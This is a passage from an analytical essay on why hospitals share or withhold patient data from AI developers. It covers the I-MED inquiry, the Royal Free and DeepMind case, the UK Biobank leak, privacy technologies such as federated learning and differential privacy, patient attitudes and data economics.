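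The regulator, the OAIC, published its findings in July 2025 in *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*. I-MED had scrambled names and patient numbers, shifted dates, grouped unusual values together and removed text from the images. Its contract forbade Annalise.ai to identify patients or pass the data on. In a very small number of cases Annalise.ai still received personal information, but it reported these errors and the material was deleted or de-identified. The privacy commissioner concluded that the data was no longer personal information, so the law did not require consent.

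She imposed no penalty, but kept the option of investigating later and declined to endorse I-MED's practices. Her office had not opened a formal investigation or compelled any documents, according to its *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise*. The finding therefore rests on information and samples that the companies supplied. A ministerial briefing released by Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA (2026), also records the decision to take no action. I-MED still spent ten months in the news and under inquiry for conduct that her office found acceptable.

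### Does liability explain withholding?

Hospitals that fear penalties for sharing data with AI developers should find the record reassuring. Neither the University of Chicago nor I-MED paid damages or a fine for doing so, although Chicago had included dates and notes that its partner in San Francisco left out. Organisations that suffered breaches or used trackers paid millions. A hospital concerned only with legal costs would remove tracking pixels and improve its security before refusing a developer's request for de-identified scans.

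The comparison has weaknesses. Hospitals have had far more breaches and trackers than AI training deals, so fewer penalties for training do not prove that each deal is safer. Patients also cannot sue over a contract they have never heard of. Chicago and I-MED had both removed direct identifiers, so their experience offers little reassurance to a hospital considering sharing raw records.

Jackson and colleagues studied hospitals bound by the same law and found that some sold data to companies while others shared much less. The law alone cannot explain the difference, though some hospitals' lawyers may read it more cautiously than others do.

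Watson, Gallifant and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering on NIH data sharing requirements*, argue that institutions largely use the penalties as reasons not to share, and systematically overestimate the chance that someone will identify a patient. They cite a study for HHS in which researchers identified only 0.013 percent of records that had been de-identified to recognised standards. At that rate, 26 patients in a file of 200,000 would be identified. But their review also reports higher rates when researchers matched names in newspaper stories to hospital records. Even after the records met the safe harbor standard, the researchers could match 10.6 percent of the names in Vermont and 3.2 percent in Maine. The rates would be much lower for patients whose accidents or illnesses had not made the news, but a hospital that treats a local celebrity or the victim of a well-known crash has reason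 to worry.

A small chance of a large loss can deter a hospital even when the deal is worthwhile on average. Suppose a hospital values a deal at $1 million and sees a 1 in 200 chance that it ends in a $20 million settlement. The expected loss is only $100,000, so a hospital that made many such deals should gain far more than it lost. A hospital that expects to make just one may still refuse, particularly if $20 million would wipe out its surplus for the year.

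US law can also punish individuals, which gives the privacy officer, who would take the blame for a leak, a further reason for caution. Knowingly disclosing identifiable records in violation of HIPAA is a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison if the motive is commercial advantage. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue an officer who followed expert advice in good faith, but an officer can avoid even that small risk by refusing to share. Except where the law requires sharing, a hospital that refuses is unlikely to be sued, even if its refusal keeps a developer from building a useful tool such as a cancer detector.

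Unclear rules encourage caution, and the dispute over trackers shows how long the uncertainty can last. In 2022 HHS warned that even visits to a hospital's public web pages could produce protected information. Hospitals sued, and in 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down a central part of that guidance. Later that year, the highest court in Massachusetts held that the state's wiretap law did not clearly cover tracking people as they browse hospital websites, but Mass General Brigham and Dana-Farber had already agreed to pay their $18.4 million.

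Contracts can reduce some of this risk. In *Hospitals are fueling AI innovation, should they own a piece of it?*, the lawyers Metnick and Rozier-Byrd recommend proper de-identification and indemnity clauses, under which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. They also warn that, as earlier class actions show, sharing data can damage a hospital's reputation. An indemnity would not repair that damage. An indemnity from Google could cover almost any settlement, but one from a start-up with six months of cash might be worthless by the time a court rules. Legal risk therefore gives hospitals a better reason to refuse small developers than large ones. It is a weak reason to refuse a rich company that offers a full indemnity and asks only for records that an independent expert has cleared.

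## What happened between the Royal Free hospital and DeepMind?

In autumn 2015, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals in north London, gave DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before, was building an app to warn clinicians of kidney injury. The trust's own doctors had approached DeepMind, and the trust withheld very little. A journalist, two official watchdogs and a patient later objected. The privacy regulator found that the trust had broken the law, so the case shows what a British hospital risked by sharing too freely.

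### The contract and the transfer

In *Prismall v Google UK*, the High Court judge Williams (2023) described how the deal began, relying largely on statements by Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped develop the app. Those statements were not tested at trial. Hughes had worked at University College London (UCL) on a system to spot acute kidney injury (AKI), a sudden loss of kidney function that can lead to dialysis or death. That project ended in 2015, and the Royal Free and UCL asked DeepMind to build a successor.

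On 29 September 2015 the hospital signed an eight-page information sharing agreement with Google UK. One purpose was to send alerts about acute kidney injury (AKI). Another was to provide analytics, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems", as part of a planned service for NHS hospitals called Patient Rescue. The agreement made the hospital the data controller and required DeepMind to follow the hospital's instructions. It let Google anonymise the records and use them for research with ethical approval. Any identifiable data had to be returned to the hospital or destroyed by 29 September 2017.

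The hospital's systems create a message each time a patient is admitted, moves or leaves, and each time a clinician orders a test or receives a result. DeepMind received these messages, which could include the patient's name, address, date of birth and ethnic origin, and sometimes a clinician's free-text notes. It also received codes for past diagnoses and procedures. The Royal Free's laboratories tested blood for local family doctors, so the data covered some people who may never have been to the hospital.

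In October 2015 the hospital sent DeepMind a live data feed that had been going to UCL, along with up to four years of older records. The contract allowed five, but much of the oldest data was unusable. DeepMind began processing records for safety testing on 18 November, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Nobody told the patients or gave them a chance to opt out. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017), the best-known critique of the deal, reports that the only outside check before the transfer was a form on which DeepMind assessed its own computer security. NHS officials reviewed that form in December, after the data had moved.

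### The public account

DeepMind announced the project on 24 February 2016. It described an app for AKI, called Streams, but did not mention how many records it held or that they identified patients. Hal Hodson, later one of the authors of the critique, revealed the scale in *New Scientist* on 29 April. Google responded that the identifiable data "can only ever be used to assist clinicians with direct patient care", a statement that the privacy campaign group medConfidential (2018) later reproduced. The contract was considerably broader than this public account:

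| Subject | The 2015 contract | What the companies said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Alerts, diagnosis and decision support for many conditions | An app for AKI, perhaps later for other emergencies such as sepsis |
| Use of AI | No specific limit | None for now, but possible later |
| Research | Allowed on anonymised records with ethical approval | Never on identifiable records |
| Links to Google's other data | No specific ban, but DeepMind had to follow the hospital's instructions | Never |

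The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, but someone who had heard only the public one would have badly underestimated what the contract allowed. In October 2015 the companies also applied for ethical approval to use machine learning to predict AKI and other deterioration, and a committee granted it on 10 November. They told the court that this was part of the wider Patient Rescue project, which they never pursued, and that they used the Royal Free's records only for Streams. The claimant's lawyers could not disprove that, but complained that nobody had explained when or why the companies dropped the wider project.

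Streams used a standard NHS decision tree and contained no AI. The tree looks for changes over time in a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. There is no public evidence that DeepMind trained a model on the Royal Free's records, although people often remember the case as one about AI training.

### Why the watchdogs rejected implied consent

The Royal Free relied on implied consent, which covers uses of data that patients would expect as part of their own treatment ("direct care"). It reasoned that clinicians would eventually use Streams to treat people.

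But Streams was not being used to treat anyone when the hospital transferred the records. Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality, raised this in a letter to the Information Commissioner (National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital’s sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016)). She thought the hospital had made too little effort to inform patients. She also noted that the contract did not cover the family doctors' blood tests, and proposed suggesting that the hospital take the data back. In December she told the hospital that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will be used for it (National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016)). She sent a further letter in February 2017, which reached the press that May (Digital Health's *DeepMind Health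 received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017)).

The number of patients in the data was also hard to justify. The Royal Free said AKI affected more than one in six of its inpatients. Powles and Hodson pointed out that as many as five in six might therefore never need the app, and that some of the patients had left the hospital for good or died.

On 3 July 2017, Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, announced that the hospital had not complied with the Data Protection Act 1998 and that patients had not been adequately informed, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). Someone who had visited the emergency department in the previous five years would not have expected a company to use their records to test an app. In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, she said she was not persuaded that testing required 1.6 million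 records. She also criticised the hospital for completing its privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had the data.

Google and DeepMind dispute claims about how much data the testing involved. Hughes said that DeepMind designed the app and ran its early tests with made-up patients, and that clinicians then opened the records of only 200 to 300 real patients. The other records were in the system, ready for use. Hughes's account makes the intrusion look smaller, but it also supports Denham's complaint, because a test on 300 patients does not obviously require the records of 1.6 million.

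The hospital could have asked for permission to share confidential records without patients' consent. The Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on such requests, but the hospital did not make one, as Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) noted when they heard the patients' appeal in *Prismall v Google*. Powles and Hodson thought this permission could have made much of the project lawful, though they doubted that it covered storing a whole hospital's records to treat a few of its patients.

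Denham did not fine the hospital. She asked it to sign an undertaking with four requirements, which SCL's *ICO Ruling on Royal Free and Google DeepMind Trial* (2017) lists:

- find a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials
- explain how it would keep patients' confidences in future trials
- complete a privacy impact assessment
- commission an outside audit

SCL observed that cynics might see no real penalty, because the hospital had only promised to do what the law already required. A fine would have been hard to justify, because the law at the time allowed one only for a breach likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and A&O Shearman doubted in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) that this breach qualified.

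The law firm Linklaters, which carried out the audit, concluded in 2018 that the hospital's use of Streams was lawful and that even the testing could count as direct care. It reasoned that sharing data breaches confidence only if it would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. Caldicott objected that the test should be what patients expect, not what clinicians find acceptable (National Data Guardian (2018)). In July 2019 Denham's office closed the matter, saying it had no outstanding concerns about how Streams was then using data. No court has ruled on whether the testing broke the duty of confidence.

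### DeepMind's defence

In May 2017 DeepMind sent a formal complaint about Powles and Hodson's paper to the journal that had published it. DeepMind alleged 37 factual errors and unsupported statements, and objected that only 28 of the paper's 102 references were academic. The journal stood by the paper and printed both the complaint and a reply from Powles and Hodson, as its editor explains in *Editorial DeepMind* (Kun, 2018).

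DeepMind argued that it did not need a care relationship with each patient because the clinicians had one, and it only stored and displayed records for them. Suppliers of family doctors' software do the same, including for patients who are currently well. Hospitals also cannot predict who will develop AKI. A healthy 25-year-old can get it after appendicitis, and about a quarter of elderly patients with a hip fracture do. Powles and Hodson had suggested fetching a patient's history only after the relevant blood test, but DeepMind called this clinically unsafe.

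This is a good argument for an app that doctors are already using, but it is weaker for the 16 months or so between the transfer and the launch, when nobody could rely on Streams for care. DeepMind said the hospital's kidney specialists had told it to process five years of history. But in 2016–17 the hospital asked DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014, so at least some of the older records cannot have been essential.

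DeepMind also denied that it could use the data as it liked. The 2015 contract allowed it to act only on the hospital's instructions, and a stricter contract had replaced it in November 2016, four months before the paper appeared. In its complaint, DeepMind called the old wording "deliberately narrowly restrictive". Seven weeks later, after Denham's ruling, it admitted in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned* that the first contract "could have been much more detailed" and that it had been wrong not to publicise the work in 2015. It also said it had underestimated both the rules on patient data and people's fears about a large technology company working in health.

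Each side was partly right. Both watchdogs' findings supported the critics' main objection, that testing was not direct care. But Powles and Hodson had also argued that DeepMind was probably a joint controller, meaning it helped decide why the data was used. Denham's undertaking instead treated DeepMind as a processor, which put the legal responsibility on the hospital.

### What each side wanted and got

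The hospital and DeepMind set out their wider hopes in a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding on 28 January 2016. The public learned of it only that June, through a freedom of information request. It proposed quarterly meetings to choose new products, such as tools to predict death or readmission, manage beds and read the heart traces of babies during labour.

According to the passages that Powles and Hodson quote, the hospital hoped for "reputational gain from a strategic alliance with an unrivalled partner" and a place at the forefront of a promising technology. DeepMind wanted a place to test its products, advice on what to build, and data for machine learning research, which Powles and Hodson interpret as its main aim. The Royal Free would become an "anchor partner", a main site for developing future projects. Powles and Hodson found nothing in the 2015 contract about what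 either side would give in return for the other's contribution.

The hospital got a working app. Streams went live in early 2017, and Royal Free London said nurses reported saving about two hours a day that they had spent looking through paper notes. Hughes estimated that the app produced 52,000 alerts. But the hospital stopped using it to detect AKI in about November 2019 and had abandoned it entirely by the end of January 2023. The court's account of what followed the memorandum does not mention the more ambitious products it described.

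DeepMind gained experience of working inside a hospital and a live product, Streams, which other NHS trusts signed up to use. As far as the public record shows, it did not get a model trained on Royal Free patients. In November 2018 its parent company, Google, announced that it would absorb Streams and its team. The hospital said that "nothing will change without our consent", according to Digital Health's *Royal Free* (2018), and in September 2019 it signed new agreements with Google Health UK. There is no evidence that anyone linked the records to Google accounts, but patients who had been reassured by DeepMind's separate identity now had their data with Google Health UK.

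### Prismall v. Google

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind, but not the hospital, on behalf of everyone whose records were in the data. He first sued under data protection law but dropped that claim in January 2022, after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Lloyd v. Google* made mass claims of this kind much harder. He then sued for misuse of private information and sought damages for loss of control over it.

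Prismall used a procedure that lets one person represent many others, but only if they all have "the same interest". Both sides agreed that each of the 1.6 million people therefore needed a realistic claim. To avoid assessing each person separately, he asked only for the minimum damages that all of them could recover. The court therefore had to consider the patient with the weakest case, who might have made one brief visit, left only trivial information in the records and made that information public. Williams decided in May 2023 that such a person had no realistic claim, so the whole action failed.

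The Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024. It said that representative claims of this type were "always going to be very difficult to bring", as quoted by Prismall's barristers, Pitt-Payne and Kosmin (2024). Sharp and the other judges stressed that they were not ruling on whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that individual claims might succeed if brought in time.

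As in *Dinerstein v. Google*, the claim failed without any court approving the data sharing. The ruling protects hospitals mainly because patients find it hard to sue as a group, and Parliament could make group claims easier. *Prismall v Google*, by the law firm Hausfeld, calls for Parliament to reconsider extending the Consumer Rights Act's more flexible group procedure to data protection.

### Training on veterans' records instead

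DeepMind eventually built an AI that predicts acute kidney injury (AKI), but with another institution's data. In 2018 it announced a partnership with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals and clinics. Tomašev and colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2019 as *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*. They trained and tested the model on de-identified VA records of 703,782 adults. Up to 48 hours in advance, it predicted 55.8 percent of AKI episodes among inpatients and 90.2 percent of episodes that later required dialysis, with two false alerts for every correct one.

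This was close to what the companies had sought ethical approval for in 2015. A developer refused by one hospital can sometimes train on records from a larger institution, so the refusal may do little to stop the product. The Royal Free is an imperfect example because nobody has shown that it refused. DeepMind may have gone to the VA because of the controversy, or because the VA had long, consistent records from many hospitals.

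The substitute data also had a serious drawback. Only about 6 percent of the patients were women, so the model had few female cases to learn from. A London hospital would need to test the model on its own patients before relying on it, and perhaps retrain it. The developer would then have to ask the hospital for data again, though for less than it first requested.

### Did other hospitals become more cautious?

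The Royal Free itself continued to work with DeepMind. It signed a new five-year agreement with the company on 10 November 2016, while both watchdogs were still examining the first agreement. Its medical director sent Caldicott the new contracts two weeks later (Powis (2016)). After her objections became public, the Royal Free said it would "continue to be bold and brave".

Two other hospitals also agreed to give DeepMind anonymised scans. Moorfields Eye Hospital would provide a million eye scans, and University College London Hospitals would provide 700 scans for planning cancer treatment. DeepMind announced both projects after the *New Scientist* report, but Moorfields had first approved work on anonymised data in October 2015, and DeepMind had approval for the cancer project in April 2016. These deals are therefore weak evidence of whether the controversy put hospitals off. The trusts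 that adopted Streams are better evidence. DeepMind said in July 2017 that it had signed stronger contracts with them than its original one with the Royal Free, so at least some hospitals were still willing to give it identifiable records for care.

There is stronger evidence that hospitals changed how they share data. DeepMind began publishing its NHS contracts, and the Royal Free had to assess privacy risks properly and explain its legal basis for sharing data. But some of the change came before the ruling. The Moorfields and cancer projects already used anonymised data and had research approval, as AI research would have required anyway.

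Some hospitals may have become less willing to share data after this case, but nobody has measured it. Hospitals rarely record refusals, so there are no counts from before and after 2017 to compare. Any decline would also be hard to attribute to this case, because the collapse of a national data scheme in 2016 and the arrival of the GDPR in 2018 gave hospitals other reasons for caution. Powles and Hodson predicted that careless deals would slow the adoption of useful technology, but they offered no data on other hospitals.

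Hospitals had a good reason to hesitate over testing. More than a year after her ruling, Denham (2018), in *Common law duty of confidentiality*, wrote that she knew of no specific guidance on how health organisations could adopt technology like Streams without breaching confidence. A hospital lawyer looking for an answer that summer would have found Linklaters saying that the Royal Free's testing was lawful and the National Data Guardian saying that Linklaters' reasoning was wrong.

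## What control is lost when data leaves, and can technology keep it?

The Royal Free's first contract required DeepMind to return or destroy any identifiable records by September 2017. A hospital that relies on such a clause has to trust the other party, because it cannot check from the outside whether hidden copies remain. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers, learned in 2026 that a data holder may know little about the copies it has shared.

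### The UK Biobank listings

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its volunteers' records for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff went through more than 160 listings. Most offered either already public statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer records of individual people, according to the charity's June report (UK Biobank, 2026). DW reported that a minister told Parliament at least one dataset seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The records contained no names or contact details. Alibaba took the listings down, and the charity believes nobody bought the data.

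UK Biobank had already moved most researchers onto a secure platform. From 2024 the platform blocked them from downloading the charity's data files but let them download the results of their own analyses, and nobody checked those results. The charity believes the people behind the listings altered the files and exported them as if they were results. Two Chinese hospitals said the culprits, a postgraduate and a temporary employee, were not registered on the projects and had used colleagues' accounts. UK Biobank cannot verify these accounts of what happened, and in June it still had no clear explanation for the third listing.

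The older copies may be harder to deal with. After UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it let about 1,500 institutions download the data to their own computers before the rules changed. About 700 institutions have not confirmed that they deleted the data, although their contracts have run out. Some researchers have also accidentally posted records online with their code, and anyone who found those records could make another copy.

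The contracts forbade all of this. They also let UK Biobank audit the institutions, but auditors can find a copy only if they look in the right place. UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved, which punished them but did not recover the data. An independent risk expert noted that without the tip-off, UK Biobank might never have known about the listings. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues from this case that approving researchers before they get access is not enough, that data holders should keep supervising how the data is used, and that institutions should be accountable for later misuse. These measures might make a hospital more careful with its passwords, but they would do nothing about copies already in circulation.

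### Models, linking and changes of partner

A trained model is harder still to take back, because it keeps what it learned even if the developer deletes the data. The only sure way to remove a hospital's contribution is to retrain the model without its data, which few developers would do willingly. The model may retain individual records as well as general patterns. UK Biobank's committee saw "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce them.

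Patients can also be identified from records without names. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid $50 for a file of nearly all the hospital stays in Washington State in 2011. The file left out names but included ages, postcodes and diagnoses. She then collected 81 newspaper reports from 2011 that named people taken to hospital after events such as car crashes, and often gave their age and home town. For 35 of the reports, or 43 percent, exactly one record in the file matched, so she could read the rest of that person's record, including conditions the newspaper had not mentioned.

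Washington's file contained more detail than the US safe harbor rules allow, and records that met those rules produced far fewer matches in the Vermont and Maine study. UK Biobank says it knows of no volunteer who has been identified without their cooperation in 14 years. This is somewhat reassuring, but an insurer or blackmailer who identified someone would have no reason to announce it. The committee complained of a lack of hard evidence on the risk and wants new research that takes the latest AI models into account. A hospital that releases a file today also can't be sure what people will be able to link it to in ten years.

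The company holding the data may also change, as it did for the Royal Free when Google absorbed the Streams team. A contract can require the hospital's consent before data passes to a new owner. But a hospital in the Royal Free's situation is negotiating with a company that already runs a system its nurses depend on. If the partner is a start-up that fails, the hospital may be negotiating with the start-up's creditors.

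### What patients accept

Patients care a good deal about what a company does with their data. Trinidad, Platt and Kardia (2020), in *The public’s comfort with sharing health data with third-party commercial companies*, analysed answers from 1,841 US adults surveyed in 2019:

| What the company would do | Fairly or very comfortable |
|---|---|
| Use DNA and health information to improve other patients' cancer care | 53% |
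| Predict how the respondent would respond to a cancer treatment | 49% |
| Share those predictions with insurers | 31% |
| Store DNA and health information | Just under 30% |
| Sell de-identified health information to a drug company | 24% |

The other possible answers were "somewhat comfortable" and "not at all comfortable", so the last row does not mean that 76 percent were opposed. Before answering, respondents watched a short video about data sharing in cancer care, which may have made them more favourable to sharing. People with degrees were more comfortable with uses meant to help patients than the least educated were. They seemed less comfortable with business uses, though that difference could be due to chance.

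*Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026) is a British study of eight online focus groups, in which 41 people discussed three scenarios in 2024. Participants were most at ease with a university cancer study using a limited set of data. A general research database made them uneasy because they could not tell who would use it or for what. They were most cautious about a scenario that combined a child's records, transfer abroad and a company.

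Most participants accepted company involvement on a condition one of them described: "I don't have concerns about companies making money as long as patients benefit." They wanted names removed but doubted that this would always prevent identification, especially for people with rare diseases. Another participant noticed that information sheets never include a promise that nobody will copy the data. The wider public may well be warier, because the groups were better off than average, nearly three-quarters of participants had a chronic illness, and many probably came from a register of people willing to hear about research.

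A hospital has practical reasons to see these opinions as a risk to itself. It needs patients to tell its doctors embarrassing things. In the US survey, 24 percent said it was fairly or very true that they would keep some things from their care providers because they could not trust them with the information. The survey did not cover whether data deals had caused this. But if a deal did make patients hold back, the hospital's doctors would have worse information for treating them, while the developer would lose little. Trinidad and colleagues also cite research in which patients said they would consider changing hospitals if theirs shared personal data without consent.

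The hospital also needs its doctors' goodwill. Kamradt, Poß-Doering and Szecsenyi (2022) interviewed eight German doctors for *Exploring Physician Perspectives on Using Real-world Care Data*. All eight would contribute de-identified records to AI research if they could see how researchers used them, but they were wary of partners with commercial interests. The sample was very small and consisted mostly of family doctors.

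People can react more mildly to a scandal than their survey answers suggest. By 22 May 2026, UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals among the roughly 425,000 volunteers it could contact, or about 1 in 2,700, and another 109 were undecided. But these volunteers had joined to help research, whereas a hospital's patients came because they were ill. Many of the volunteers who complained were angriest about learning of the listings from the news, and a hospital could avoid some of that anger by informing people promptly.

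### Keeping the records in place

A secure data environment limits copying most directly, because the records stay on a system that the hospital or its supplier runs. In a well-run environment, a person or program checks each results file before users can take it out, a step often called an airlock. UK Biobank's platform otherwise followed this design but had no airlock.

UK Biobank estimated that manual checks at its scale would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it planned an automated system for early 2027. When it suspended the platform on 23 April 2026, it had to notify 28,582 researchers. Some had analyses cut off halfway, and some warned that they would miss thesis deadlines. UK Biobank first expected to reopen the platform in early May. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that it was still waiting for official approval in mid-November, although its chief executive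 had said on 22 October that a security firm had cleared the platform. Before the suspension, researchers working on scans had objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank had let some of them keep using downloaded data.

AI training adds to the design's problems. A checker can confirm that no figure in a table of averages describes a single patient, but nobody can read through the millions or billions of numbers in a trained model to see whether they contain a patient's record. The hospital can let the model out and accept the risk, or make the developer run it inside the environment, which is little use to a company that wants to sell it elsewhere. Whoever runs the environment also decides who gets in, which matters when the operator is a company such as Epic, the records supplier, which has a closed environment of its own.

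Federated learning takes the opposite approach and moves the model to the data. Suppose three hospitals hold 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 scans:

1. A central server sends each hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and returns the changed model, or just the changes.
3. The server averages the three versions in proportion to the number of scans, so the largest hospital counts for 60 percent.
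4. The server sends out the average, and the hospitals repeat the process until the model stops improving.

The scans stay in their hospitals, but the model changes each hospital sends out reflect its scans, and an attacker can sometimes work backwards from the changes to the scans. Encryption can hide each hospital's changes from the server, but this slows training. Everyone in the project still receives the finished model, along with anything it has memorised.

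Li, Funk and Saeed (2026) point out in *Beyond Federated Learning* that standard federated learning also requires every hospital to run the same type of model. A more mundane problem is that nobody can look at all the data together. Wang and colleagues stress that much of an engineer's work is finding gaps and errors in the actual tables. If one hospital records a normal blood sugar as 90 and another as 5, because they use different units, anyone who saw both columns would spot the mismatch within minutes. An engineer who sees only model updates may just find that the model performs badly. These problems are real, though both teams have some interest in dwelling on them because they propose alternatives of their own.

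In 2022 a group led from the University of Pennsylvania reported using the method to train a model to outline brain tumours, with scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The model outperformed one trained only on public scans. Each site contributed fewer than 90 patients on average, and the cancer is rare enough that no single hospital sees it often. The study is good evidence that hospitals will join a research project on these terms, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a company that wanted a large share of their records.

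### Hiding the individual

Neither approach stops a finished model from giving away something about a particular patient. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one patient's records are missing from the second. A procedure M is differentially private, at a level written ε (epsilon), if for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

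Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including any one patient can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so a result that had a 20 percent chance without Mrs Jones's records has at most a 22.1 percent chance with them. Someone who sees the result learns almost nothing about whether she was in the data. If ε is 3, the factor is about 20, and the guarantee is much weaker. The ε values of separate releases also add up, so ten releases at 0.1 give a combined ε of 1. A hospital therefore has to limit how many questions it answers if it wants to keep the guarantee strong.

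To train a model with differential privacy, the developer limits how much any one patient's data can change the model at each step and adds noise to the combined change. Training takes longer, and the model is usually less accurate. Wang and colleagues note that accuracy falls most for complex models and for groups with few patients in the data. Small groups are affected because noise that hides one person among 100,000 can also hide a pattern that only 50 people share. Patients with rare diseases, who are the easiest to identify, are therefore among those for whom the model loses the most accuracy.

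Differential privacy's guarantee covers what comes out of training. It doesn't protect the raw records from whoever holds them during training, so a hospital would combine it with federated learning or a secure environment. The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to the results of its 2020 census of about 331 million people, but publishing statistics is much easier than training a large model on medical records.

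Less formal ways of disguising records can fail without obvious signs. Wang and colleagues tested several methods of altering the numbers in intensive care records while keeping the records visible and usable for researchers. One method preserved nearly all the statistical properties the team wanted to keep, but an attacker could largely reverse it.

### Controlling what a source contributes

These tools limit what others learn about patients, but they don't let the hospital control how anyone uses the trained model. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, a 2025 essay by Trask and Strahm for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes attribution-based control. A system has this if data owners can control which of the AI's predictions their data supports, and users can control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

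Ordinary training blends every source into the same set of numbers, so a hospital cannot control how the model uses its records. Trask and Strahm propose keeping the sources separate. Each hospital could train its own section of a larger model, or keep its records in a separate store that the model draws on when it answers. A doctor with a question about a rare drug reaction might then select two hospitals as sources. If only one permits the use, the answer draws on that hospital alone, and that hospital receives a fee. A hospital could also withdraw its section later, and the model would lose most of what it had learned from that hospital's data.

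This comes closer than the other tools to making sharing reversible. It would still not retract answers already given, and a user who had saved enough of them could train another model on them. It is also not obvious how to divide a fee when an answer depends on two hospitals' combined data.

Trask and Strahm say the running costs would be comparable to those of HTTPS, the encryption that protects ordinary web pages. That may be fair for secure enclaves, which process data in a sealed-off part of a chip. It seems doubtful for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout, for which Wang and colleagues cite substantial slowdowns even with moderate-sized models. Trask and Strahm call the system "an achievable present reality", but they also say that no one has yet assembled its components, and they want the US government to fund the work. *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)*,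 from OpenMined, the non-profit that Trask founded, also describes combining the techniques as a goal.

### Would such tools unlock sharing?

Trask and Strahm believe that loss of control is why hospitals, banks and research institutions often refuse to share data with AI companies. If so, better tools should make them more willing, and in at least one case sharing explicitly depends on a tool. In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed that volunteers' GP records would not go onto UK Biobank's platform until it could check what researchers took out. If the records are added once the checks work, that will be decent evidence that technology can enable data sharing, at least for a charity whose purpose is to share data.

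When a company is involved, a hospital must also settle who can use the model and who gets paid for it. Suppose a company sells the detector trained on the three hospitals' 100,000 scans. The smallest hospital supplied a tenth of the scans, but it may have supplied most of the examples of a rare tumour, and the averaging does not show what those examples were worth. The company might also sell the detector to a rival clinic across the road. Federated learning neither prevents this nor pays the hospitals for it, so they need a contract, which has the same enforcement problems as before. Li and colleagues observe that health institutions increasingly regard their clinical know-how, as well as their records, as a competitive asset. A hospital that uses federated learning gives away some of that know-how even though it keeps its records.

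An institution also remains answerable for its data when another company supplies the technology. In the UK Biobank case, staff at Chinese hospitals apparently took the data from a platform supplied by an American company, but UK Biobank wrote to the volunteers and apologised. A hospital whose patients' data turned up in someone else's model could expect to do the same, even if it had never sent a record anywhere.

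The tools also don't address many of the patients' objections. People in the focus groups worried about hackers and copies, which encryption and airlocks can help with, but they also asked who would profit and whether patients would benefit. A patient who objects to a drug company profiting from her records has little reason to change her mind just because the company never sees them.

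## Would a hospital gain by sharing if law and privacy were no obstacle?

Even if law and privacy were no obstacle, many hospitals would lose money by sharing their records unless the developer paid them well. Preparing the records is expensive, and most of the benefit goes to patients and companies elsewhere, so a hospital might still refuse.

### Who gains from shared data

Economists call data non-rival because one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Any number of companies can train on the same million scans, whereas a kilogram of rice is gone once a household eats it. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that society therefore gains when many firms use the same data, even after allowing for privacy. An earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti (2019), gives the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer. If each hospital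 trains the software only on its own patients, every hospital gets worse software than if developers could use images from the whole country.

The 2019 version also gives a rough idea of how much worse. In image-recognition tests by Google and Facebook, doubling the number of training images cut errors by about 6 percent on average. At that rate, if ten hospitals of equal size pooled their images, the resulting model would make about 17 percent fewer errors than one trained by a single hospital. But the tenth hospital to join would reduce errors by less than 1 percent. Each hospital can reasonably conclude that its absence would hardly matter, and if they all stay out for that reason, there is no pool. The tests used ordinary photographs, so medical results may differ. A hospital that treats a rare cancer could also matter far more than its size suggests.

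Mullainathan and Obermeyer call open data "a classic public good". Once a hospital has published its records, it cannot charge the people who use them, and it receives only a small part of the benefit. In *Comment on “Health Data Platforms”*, Papyan, Donoho and Donoho (2024) point to MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Researchers still use it decades later, long after better models replaced the ones its creators first trained on it. The creators gained some fame, but most of the value went to other people.

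A hospital that keeps its records behind a login can shut out anyone who doesn't pay. The public-good argument therefore explains well why hospitals rarely publish their data for free, but not why they don't sell it.

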